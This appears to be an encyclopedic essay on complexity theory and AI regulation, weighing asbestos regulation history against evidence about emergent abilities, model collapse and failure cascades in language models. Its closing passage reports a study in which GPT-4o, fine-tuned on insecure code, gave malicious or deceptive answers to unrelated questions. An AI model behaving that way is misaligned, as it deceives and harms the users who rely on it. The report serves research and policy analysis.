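# Complex adaptive systems and the case against rule-based AI regulation

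## What complex adaptive systems are, and the argument built on them

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to their surroundings, which makes the whole hard to predict from the parts. Biologists apply the term to ant colonies and immune systems, and social scientists apply it to languages, economies and political systems. In recent years, some engineers, legal scholars and policy writers have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments usually regulate dangerous products by setting binding requirements in advance. Many of these writers argue that this approach will work badly for AI, and that governments need arrangements they can revise as they learn.

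### Simple, complicated and complex systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave an early, rough definition of a complex system as one with a large number of parts that interact in a way that is not simple. He called the whole more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that someone who knows the parts, and the laws by which they interact, still cannot easily work out how the whole will behave. Such properties of the whole are usually called emergent. *Complexity in Global Governance* (2014), a law article about climate policy, adds nonlinearity, which means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. It cautions that tiny changes with enormous consequences are fairly rare. More often, small changes slowly build up and shift the system in ways that people may understand without being able to predict them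 fully.

Many systems fit Simon's definition but never adapt. When grains of sand fall one at a time onto a pile, part of it eventually slides, but nobody can predict which grain will set off the avalanche or how big it will be. New Paradigms Forum's *Complexity Science* uses the sand pile to illustrate complex systems in general, and treats complex adaptive systems as a special case in which the elements can change and "learn" from their interaction. John Holland, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, the American research centre where much of the field took shape after 1986, described the parts of such a system as agents that follow rules and change those rules as they gain experience. Sand grains can't do this, but traders in a market can. A trader who lost money last week trades differently this week, and other traders notice and respond, so the market no longer behaves as it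 did when the first trader studied it.

A pressure valve is a simple system. It opens at a set pressure, and if it sticks, an engineer can find the worn spring. An airliner is complicated. It has a vast number of parts, but its designers specified how they interact, so a team with the drawings can predict what the aircraft will do. City traffic is complex and adaptive. When a city widens a congested road, some people who used to take the train or leave home at six start driving on it at eight, and much of the time saving that justified the work disappears.

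In the argument about regulation, "simple" covers the airliner too, because it describes any regulated object with stable properties and a traceable line from cause to harm, however many parts the object has. Braden Allenby, an engineer and ethicist at Arizona State University, uses the word this way in *World Wide Weird*, a 2021 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. General Electric fits its jet engines with sensors and feeds the readings into machine-learning systems. The engines on Emirates' Boeing 777s produced 10 gigabytes every few seconds, and the airline used the analysis to halve unscheduled maintenance. Allenby calls this a simple system because one company designed it, controls it and knows what it is for. Self-driving cars also carry sensors and pool their data, but Allenby classes them as a complex adaptive system because they share the road with children on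 bicycles, and because the law, insurers and public expectations all change in response to them. Both examples use machine learning, so on this account a system's complexity depends mostly on its setting, not on whether it contains AI.

Definitions of a complex adaptive system vary in breadth. *Encountering Law's Complexity*, the introduction to a collection of essays on complexity theory and law, says the field has no agreed definition and instead lists common characteristics, including the lack of a central controller and long stable periods interrupted by sudden change. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Governing complexity* (2021) describes work by environmental governance researchers that lists six characteristics: self-organization, emergence, networks, feedbacks, nonlinearity and uncertainty. New America's *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI* (2024) uses a broader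 definition that covers any sufficiently large collection of interacting agents. By that definition, almost any industry would seem to qualify, including those that governments already regulate with ordinary rules.

### One reactor at three levels

Ten years before the jet-engine comparison, Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at the same university, set out a more detailed scheme in their book *The Techno-Human Condition*. *We've made a world we cannot control* (Allenby and Sarewitz, 2011) summarised the scheme for New Scientist two months after the Fukushima nuclear disaster and applied all three of its levels to a nuclear reactor.

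At Level I, the reactor is a machine that supplies electricity steadily and reliably. Its engineering may be intricate, but people can say what it is for and whether it works. At Level II, the same reactor feeds a grid that people depend on and that connects to manufacturing, transport and communication networks. At Level III, the reactor is part of a tangle of human, built and natural systems that includes the movement of tectonic plates, public fear of climate change and the demand for higher living standards. Allenby and Sarewitz think nobody will ever fully understand this tangle. Engineers and policymakers ordinarily work by tracing causes to effects, which suits Level I. Allenby and Sarewitz hold that this method applies only weakly at Level II and can do more harm than good at Level III.

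Allenby and Sarewitz propose a milder remedy than this strong claim might suggest. They want institutions to consult a wider range of world views and imagine more possible futures, and they cite as examples farmers who hedge against uncertain weather and aircraft carrier crews who build continual learning into their operations. They also say that democracies' existing ways of handling disagreement are the right foundation. They do not suggest dropping reactor safety standards on the grounds that earthquakes are unpredictable.

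That omission matters for AI. A single nuclear reactor exists at all three levels at once, and which level is relevant depends on the question. Whether a relief valve opens at the right pressure is a Level I question, and a regulator can require a test. At Level III, no test can settle whether closing reactors will push a country towards coal, or what voters will then do. So showing that a technology has unpredictable effects at Level III is not enough to show that rules aimed at Level I are useless.

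### How the idea entered law

Legal scholars were using complexity theory well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Complexity Theory as a Paradigm for the Dynamical Law-and-Society System* (1996), the American law professor J.B. Ruhl objected to asking only how law changes society or only how society changes law. He treated the two as one system, in which the state of each component depends nonlinearly on the state of all the others a moment earlier. Such systems produce surprises. In chaos, fixed rules generate behaviour that looks random. In emergence, the parts organise themselves into patterns that change the system's course. In catastrophe, the system shifts suddenly into a very different state. A law can therefore fail to achieve its purpose even if everybody obeys it.

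Ruhl criticized reductionism, the belief that one can understand a complex phenomenon by taking it apart, studying the pieces and putting them back together. Ruhl thought American government had piled one agency on another on that assumption. Ruhl admits to "a bit of a fiction" in supposing that science could completely describe law and society, and leaves aside the mathematics of dynamical systems. The article offers an analogy with a useful vocabulary, but no measurements showing that any particular legal system behaves chaotically.

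Ruhl opens the article by asking the reader to imagine driving in a world with no speed limits, lights or stop signs, and then in one with lights at every corner and speed zones that change every block. Nobody would choose either. Traffic is a clear example of a complex adaptive system, and a moderate number of fixed, enforceable rules improves it, which makes the example awkward for anyone who uses complexity to argue against rules in general. Ruhl's proposals also differ from those people now draw from the same theory. Ruhl put common-law rights first, asked Congress for fuller statutes where regulation was necessary, and wanted courts and Congress to defer less to agencies, while much current writing on AI would give regulators more room to adjust.

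Environmental lawyers developed the criticism further. *Complexity in Global Governance* adopts Ruhl's charge that environmental law is stuck in a "reductionist, linear, predictivist mentality", and its material on wetlands illustrates the problem. Developers and farmers converted wetlands in innumerable small steps that together caused large-scale destruction. A regulator who judges each conversion separately will not foresee the total loss. The article also counts the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty built around numerical limits on emissions, as a failure of top-down design, but it grants that nobody can know how well a regime based on Ruhl's ideas would have worked.

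The paper also admits that by 2014 governments had tried few of these theories in actual policy, especially on a large scale. It acknowledges, too, that officials under George W. Bush invoked "adaptive management", which environmentalists had long requested, to try to remove firm limits on logging in national forests.

### Rule-based regulation, hard law and soft law

Rule-based regulation means setting binding requirements in advance for defined categories of product or conduct, which officials can change only by formal procedure. Typically, a legislature passes a statute that names a category and a purpose and leaves the details to an agency. The agency studies the hazard, publishes a draft, takes comments from companies and the public, and issues a final rule that firms can check their compliance against, such as a concentration limit or a test that a product must pass before sale. Inspectors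 look for breaches, the agency imposes penalties, and judges settle disputes by applying the rule and, where its wording doesn't cover the case, the reasons behind it. To change the rule, the agency has to repeat most of the rulemaking process.

The law's slowness comes partly from qualities that make it useful. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland notes that law works by being predictable and broadly applicable. Askland worries that regulations often capture a "snapshot" of a technology that is already changing. In information privacy, for example, legislators write rules around particular technologies and practices, and the practices then change until the wording no longer covers them.

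Statutes and regulations of this kind are hard law, which a state can enforce. Soft law consists of standards, codes, guidelines and commitments that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. According to *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, soft law is already filling a gap left by an inattentive Congress and overwhelmed agencies. Adaptive law need not be soft, since a binding statute can require its own review every two years, and soft law need not be adaptive, since a voluntary code can go unrevised for twenty. Writers on AI often confuse the two. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Regulation fit for complexity* distinguishes them, calling for adaptive regulation and a mindset of navigating complex systems instead of controlling them,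 while retaining formal oversight by a regulatory authority as one component.

### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the case against rule-based regulation of AI runs as follows.

1. AI is a complex adaptive system.
2. Rule-based regulation suits simple systems, which hold still while officials study them and whose harms officials can trace to a cause.
3. Rule-based regulation fails on complex adaptive systems, for three reasons. Its cycle time, from noticing a problem to having a rule in force, is too slow. Regulators know too little about how the system will behave. And the categories in the rules are too narrow to catch effects that arise between them.
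4. Governance of AI should therefore be agile and adaptive, and should rely partly on soft law.

Writers often support the argument with two comparisons. They use asbestos as an example of a simple hazard that fixed rules could handle. They use central planning, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's criticism of it, as an example of what happens when officials try to direct a system they cannot know. Adam Thierer applies the second comparison to AI in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026). Different writers supply different steps of the argument, and few of them would accept all four.

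The argument depends on what "fails" means. The Stockholm Resilience Centre claims that top-down regulation alone is often not sufficient, which is a reason to add to rules rather than replace them. To justify replacing them, one has to show that they do no good, or do harm. Even then, the failure of fixed rules does not by itself show that flexible ones will succeed, because an agile regulator faces the same unpredictable system with the same limited knowledge. *Encountering Law's Complexity* acknowledges this, and promises from flexible law only "the possibility of failing less frequently and reacting more adeptly". Peter French, whose ethics centre funded the early work behind the collection by Marchant and colleagues, went further in its foreword and admitted that he did not know what form the new legal machinery should take.

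### Who holds which version

Allenby comes closest to making the full argument, but spreads it across several texts. On speed, Allenby writes in a 2015 article, quoted in Slashdot's *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Humanity*, that technology now changes so fast that it decouples from "governance mechanisms of all kinds". On knowledge, Allenby (2009), in *The Industrial Ecology of Emerging Technologies*, uses the example of the railways. Before them, English towns kept their own time, with London 14 minutes ahead of Bridgewater, and for a while American train companies each ran on their own clock, so Pittsburgh had six. Standard time arose because the railways needed coordination, and Allenby thinks that projecting such effects beforehand is "probably impossible", since people had no concept of what they would have had to predict. On scope, *World Wide Weird* gives the example of the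 European Union's data protection law, which Allenby says protects privacy at home but gives Chinese developers an advantage in data. Yet the same essay, which mentions neither asbestos nor central planning, recommends continuing with incremental responses to immediate problems while making institutions more agile over the long run.

Thibault Schrepel gives the most compact version of the argument in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, published in the Network Law Review. Schrepel holds that AI evolves through emergent properties that can't be predicted, while EU lawmakers still draft rules with a "linear mindset". He proposes adaptive regulation, which would still rely on rules but make them modular and add real-time sensing.

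Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, examines the European Union's AI rules and the American government's provisions for its own use of AI, and finds that both address specific products and uses whose risks people have already largely identified. Neither deals with the surrounding network of developers, funders, deployers and users, where Howell expects the surprises to arise. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) states most clearly the idea that rules suit simpler systems. It grants that ordinary risk management worked well for older data-analysis software, but argues that policymakers are mistaking generative AI for more of the same. It compares AI regulation to a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk sixty yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, a precaution suited to bolting horses. The essay claims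 that more people came to harm after the repeal in 1896, because nobody had learned how fast the vehicles could go, but gives no casualty figures. It advises policymakers to resist the rush to regulate.

Other writers start from complexity and want more government. EAC-PM (2024), a working paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, calls AI a complex adaptive system and proposes partitions between systems, manual overrides, "authorization chokepoints" and a specialised regulator. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) also draw on the study of complex adaptive systems in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. The journal version, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), calls for early intervention and for risk thresholds that trigger a regulatory response. Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, whose article the Center for Human-Compatible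 AI's *When Code Isn't Law* (2024) summarises, accept that the behaviour of AI systems emerges unpredictably from training, but they would adapt the expert-agency model used for aviation and nuclear power rather than abandon it.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser focus on the regulatory institution. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, they want regulators to keep gathering evidence throughout a rule's life and to improve how they learn. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, makes the least sweeping argument of the group. In *Complexity and Governance*, he lists five ways complex systems turn disastrous, including incompetence, design flaws, accidents in which nobody did anything wrong, and events that nobody foresaw. He writes that better regulation, modular design and keeping chemical plants away from houses could stop some of these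 disasters, "but certainly not all of them".

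## Asbestos and the regulation of a single hazardous substance

Asbestos is about as close to a simple system as a dangerous product can be, so if fixed rules suit simple systems, they ought to work on asbestos. It is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and most solvents. Its properties do not change, and an inspector can count its fibres in a sample of air. People who breathe its dust can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that has few other causes.

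### Finding the hazard and setting a limit

British doctors described asbestosis in the 1920s. In 1930 the factory doctor E.R.A. Merewether and the engineer C.W. Price reported that about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they examined had scarred lungs, and Britain introduced dust-control rules for the industry the next year. The US Public Health Service suggested a provisional dust limit in 1938. Both measures targeted asbestosis, because the evidence on cancer came later. Richard Doll linked asbestos work to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1960 the pathologist Chris Wagner and colleagues linked asbestos to mesothelioma in a South African mining district, including in patients who had never worked in a mine.

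The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began regulating asbestos in 1971 with a limit of 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air. It lowered the limit several times, to 0.2 fibres by 1991 (Judge Smith, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991), and the limit has been 0.1 since 1994. OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at 0.2 fibres would cause 6.7 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers, and that halving the limit would reduce this to 3.4. That is still a lot of deaths for a legal level of exposure, but the method worked roughly as its designers intended. OSHA kept regulating the same substance in the same unit, and lowered the limit as the evidence grew.

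Even the question of how to count fibres led to litigation. Environmental Law Reporter's *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock* summarises a dispute over whether OSHA could adopt a new measurement protocol that it had not used in its studies of what employers could achieve. The court allowed this, partly because the protocol differed little from the methods OSHA's laboratories and the industry already favoured.

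### The 1989 ban and the court that struck it down

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that no other agency could regulate asbestos throughout its life cycle. OSHA covered workplaces, and other agencies covered consumer products and mines, which left gaps around repair, installation and ordinary wear. A workplace limit, for example, doesn't protect a homeowner who drills into an old ceiling. The EPA therefore used the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which allowed it to restrict a chemical across industries.

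The EPA announced in 1979 that it intended to regulate asbestos. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk. The EPA's final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), would have banned the manufacture, import, processing and sale of almost all asbestos products in stages, with the last bans on manufacture starting in 1996. The agency expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money, at a cost of $450–800 million.

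In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, threw out most of the rule. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous, that the EPA could treat all fibre types alike, and that it could use this statute for a problem that spanned many industries. But the Act told the agency to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection, and listed its options from outright bans down to warning labels and public notices. The court read the list as ranked by burden, so before the EPA could ban a product, it had to work out the costs and benefits of the milder options and show that none would do. The agency had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation and one with no asbestos production. It had not assessed anything in between because it believed that no level of exposure was safe.

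Smith also objected to the EPA's arithmetic. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43–76 million each. The EPA had counted lives only up to the year 2000, then cited later lives as an extra, unquantified benefit. Smith noted that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the EPA stopped counting, and concluded that the agency couldn't rely on benefits it had chosen not to calculate. This is a fair point about proof, but for a disease that takes decades to appear, it also suggests that the official figures were much too low. The EPA had also estimated some exposures by analogy with similar jobs, which raised the expected benefits by more than a third. It adopted this method after the public hearings had closed, so opponents had no chance to question it.

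The ruling also considered the dangers of asbestos substitutes. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes, but older cars had brake systems designed around asbestos. A study the EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers warned that safe replacement linings for these cars might not be available soon. Less effective linings could cause more road deaths. The likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose production involves vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. In separate proceedings, the EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as twenty cancer deaths a year, which strict controls might cut to one. The agency replied that it should not have to measure the risks of every replacement before acting on a well-known danger. Smith answered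 that "a death is a death", and that the EPA had to weigh credible evidence about substitutes when someone presented it.

The court left in place the ban on new uses and on products that American firms had stopped making or importing by July 1989. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the decision the EPA stopped using the Act to ban chemicals, and that people long considered it a dead letter.

US Geological Survey figures show American asbestos consumption falling from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year or less by the early 2020s, mostly without a general ban in force. Workplace limits contributed, as did lawsuits and bans on particular products, such as one that Smith mentions on consumer patching compounds containing breathable asbestos. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit ruled for an insulation worker in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, which Gelman (2026) credits in *No Standing,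 Asbestos Ban Stands* with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. It's hard to say how much of the fall each of these caused.

### The 2016 amendment and the 2024 rule

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording and told the EPA to judge whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency now considers cost only when it chooses restrictions. Robert Sussman, a lawyer for the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group, says in the group's *Tracing the Path to Progress* that Congress made these changes precisely so that the EPA could ban asbestos and other substances it had failed to regulate.

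The rule took another eight years. The EPA at first left asbestos already installed in buildings out of its risk evaluations, but in 2019 a different appeals court ruled that it could not exclude such "legacy uses". EPA (2021) explains that the agency then planned a supplemental evaluation covering these uses and other fibre types. The rule issued in March 2024 covers only chrysotile, or white asbestos, and its remaining uses, such as diaphragms in chlorine plants, sheet gaskets and replacement brakes. The deadlines for ending these uses range from months to years. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* reports that Olin, one of the few American companies that still used asbestos to make chlorine, withdrew its challenge in 2026 while asking the EPA for two more years.

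The 2024 rule is in force. The EPA began to reconsider it in 2025 but dropped the reconsideration that July. Chemical industry groups challenged the ban in court as too broad, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning an injury that entitled them to sue. The Fifth Circuit therefore never decided whether the ban was lawful.

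Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 recognised uses, and Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the court rejected both the agency's legal reasoning and its evidence. So the burden of proof is still heavy, even without the wording that defeated the first asbestos ban. At the asbestos hearing, a government lawyer said that if the EPA cannot ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical" (ADAO, 2026).

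### Bans in Europe, and the deaths that continue

Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. A 1999 European Union directive required all member states to ban the remaining uses by 2005, with a narrow exemption for chlorine plants. France had introduced its ban in 1997, and Canada, then a major exporter, challenged it at the World Trade Organization. Canada argued that France could protect its workers through "controlled use", much as American industry had argued for workplace controls. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2001 that France could choose its own level of protection, and that controlled use would not achieve it. In the United States, the EPA had lost because it had not proved that controls would fall short. The mineral and much of the evidence were the same in both cases, so most of the difference seems to lie in which side bore the burden of proof.

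But Europe was slow to act. Britain banned white asbestos almost seventy years after Merewether and Price's report. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, still attributes around 5,000 deaths a year to past asbestos exposure. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 2,597 deaths from mesothelioma in 2015, slightly more than in 1999. The total for all asbestos diseases is higher but less certain, because lung cancers caused by asbestos look much like those caused by smoking. National Law Review gives an unofficial estimate of 40,000 American deaths a year.

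### What the comparison can support

No well-known author seems to have argued that asbestos was an easy problem for rules, so the idea is better treated as a test of the complexity argument than as any particular writer's position. People who compare AI with asbestos in print usually make a different point, and none of the four sources below presents asbestos as a success for fixed rules. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) reports that its director, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, warned that badly made medical AI could, like asbestos, cause widespread harm that takes time to show. In Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, Doctorow, a writer, calls AI the asbestos that society is putting in its walls, for later generations to dig out. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* likens AI policy to the early years of chemical regulation,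 when officials had neither the data nor agreed methods for judging hundreds of new substances, and fought over asbestos among others. Steffen Foss Hansen draws a similar lesson for nanotechnology in Nanowerk's *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology*, which includes asbestos among several cases in which governments ignored early warnings.

Asbestos may still suit rules better than AI does. OSHA could cut its limit from 12 fibres to 0.1 without redefining what it was regulating, because chrysotile fibres were the same in 1994 as in 1971. AI models differ substantially even when released only two years apart. In the Network Law Review, Schrepel similarly contrasts AI with water, which obeys constant physical laws.

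But asbestos took a long time to regulate, even though it is stable and predictable. Forty-five years passed between the EPA's first notice and the 2024 ban. The agency spent ten years developing its first rule, and another twenty-five passed between the court's decision and the change in the law. Long before that, companies had kept quiet about what they knew. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made brake linings, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the leading American asbestos company, that the less said about asbestos the better. The European Environment Agency includes ignored warnings and manufactured doubt in its lessons from past hazards. Secrecy, litigation and demanding standards of proof can delay a rule on any product, so a delay in regulating AI is not by itself evidence that complexity was to blame.

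Proponents of the complexity argument could reply that if regulating a mineral took this long, rules will do even worse with a technology that changes every few months. This is plausible, and it is the strongest argument they could draw from the asbestos case. But the case doesn't show how much worse, because a good part of the American delay came from one phrase in one statute, which Congress could have deleted at any time.

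It's also doubtful that asbestos was a simple case. The mineral itself was simple, but people put it in brakes, cement, roofing and fireproof gloves, and every ban pushed manufacturers towards substitutes with risks of their own. Asbestos already in buildings poses different problems in different places. A 1986 law on asbestos in schools covered more than 30,000 of them and required the EPA to take account of how each building was used, but didn't specify how. Smith's criticism of the EPA over brakes and pipes was essentially that it had ignored how the rest of the system would respond. He had a point, but in practice the agency had more to prove with each interaction it had to consider, and most of the ban was overturned. AI companies could likewise demand proof about each interaction from a regulator that has to account for system-wide effects before it acts.

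The workplace limits on asbestos did some good, so if asbestos counts as a complex system, fixed rules can help in such a system, and the argument needs a different example of a simple hazard. Otherwise, something other than complexity caused most of the delay.

Mesothelioma's long latency also complicates adaptive regulation. The disease usually appears twenty to fifty years after exposure, so a regulator who revised the rules in response to new deaths would always be acting on working conditions from decades earlier. Air samples can reveal exposure much sooner, but only once someone knows to count fibres.

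## Whether AI is a complex adaptive system

The argument depends on its first premise, that AI is a complex adaptive system. Kolt and colleagues defend this premise in the most detail. Their five properties are nonlinear growth, unpredictable emergence of new abilities, feedback loops, cascading failures, and tail risks (rare events with very large consequences). They look for these in AI systems, in how companies develop them, and in the environments where people use them. A property found in one of these three areas may be missing from the others.

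### Growth

The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues, and language training sets have recently tripled in size each year. Even at fourfold a year, computing power would multiply by more than 250 million over fourteen years. The likely cause is a loop in which better models attract investment, which pays for more chips, which are used to train better models.

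Exponential growth is weak evidence of complexity. Savings at a fixed interest rate also grow exponentially, and the bank can calculate the balance ten years ahead. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, describes computing power as doubling roughly every six months since 2010, and a trend that steady is one of the easier things to forecast about AI. It matters more whether the extra computing power has effects that nobody can predict.

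### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). If every ability improved just as smoothly, a developer could test a small model and know what a large one would do.

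*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that nobody could have predicted by extending the results of smaller models. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Three-digit addition is the standard example. An early model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than guessing when shown one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

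Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), blamed the scoring. They assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the model's size N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−L(N)), and the chance of getting k tokens right in a row is roughly that number to the power k. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting a five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who gives no credit for partly correct answers will see almost no ability and then a sudden jump.

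To test this, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts, which is almost the phrase Herbert Simon used to define a complex system.

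Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reported that loss on six of their tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat, but noted that they couldn't use this to predict when accuracy would jump. Later work casts doubt on the mirage explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models on exam questions with two continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only after training loss fell below a certain level.

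Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. On long addition problems, models of the same size often split into a group that had learned the method and a group that hadn't, with few in between. The odds of learning the method rose gradually with size. They saw the same split when they partly reset an existing language model 80 times and retrained it on exam questions, and it persisted under continuous scoring. So the jump can be real for any one model while its probability changes smoothly with size. Most developers can afford only one full-size training run, so they would see the jump but not the gradual change in probability.

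Abilities can also depart from the curve without leaping suddenly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18. On the rest, performance fluctuated, got worse with size, rose and then fell, or showed no trend. Training loss is much more predictable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that its scaling law holds even for models with 4 million parameters, provided researchers try enough training settings. They couldn't reliably detect the law with 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They also rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities.

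In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), complexity scientists based mostly at the Santa Fe Institute, judge the evidence for emergence in language models so far to be provocative but incomplete. They say emergence in their field requires a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system does, and that it doesn't have to be sudden. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find something comparable inside the network, and high test scores can't establish that.

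The dispute over jumps therefore settles less than both sides tend to suggest. Regulators have reason to worry that particular abilities are hard to forecast, and the later experiments support that worry. But a sand pile is unpredictable too, so unpredictability doesn't show that a system is adapting.

### Feedback loops and model collapse

Kolt and colleagues list several feedback loops in AI, in which a system's output comes back as input. Recommendation software learns from what people click, and people click on what it recommends. Workers paid to label training data for one AI hand the job to another. Software that estimates house prices influences the prices it later learns from.

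A feedback loop can amplify errors or damp them, and the one in the housing example damps them. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (2022), which Kolt and colleagues cite, Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu studied the price estimates on the property website Zillow. They found that sellers and buyers respond to the estimates, and the estimates respond to sales, but each step passes on only part of an error, so errors fade. The shock of the March 2020 pandemic emergency was gone within a few months.

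The loop that has attracted most attention is models training on text that other models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the resulting damage model collapse. Rare things disappear first, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains with a die. If you roll it ten times, there is about a one in six chance that you never see a 2. If you don't, a new die built from those rolls will have no 2 on it, and neither will any die built from its rolls. A language model likewise learns from a limited sample, and the next generation loses whatever that sample misses. Errors in how the model fits its data add to the loss.

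Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small Meta model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned a new model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better), rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits. When they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, performance declined only slightly.

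That last result suggests that keeping the old data matters a great deal. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, loss rose every time. When they added the output to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that, for a simple linear model, error keeps growing when data is replaced. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis and proved that error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates. Image models' errors rose slowly even with accumulating data, and the faces they drew lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on an accumulated mixture can still perform worse than one trained only on real data.

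Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and counted eight definitions, some of which contradict each other. They think the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers throw away all their old data, which developers don't do, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Schaeffer and Koyejo worked on this paper, the children's-stories experiment and the mirage paper, so much of the sceptical case in both disputes comes from the same people.

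*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share was rising faster each year. Older human writing is still available, so the experiments that accumulated data look closer to reality than those that replaced it. The feedback loop exists, but the evidence doesn't show it growing out of control.

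### Cascades and tail risks

A failure cascades when damage to one part of a network spreads to others. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that disrupts internet connections, causing more power cuts. They expect something similar from AI because many products use the same few underlying models, so one defect can appear in all of them. They also cite research showing that a flaw in one area can come with flaws elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. This shows that failures can occur together inside one model, but not that they cascade.

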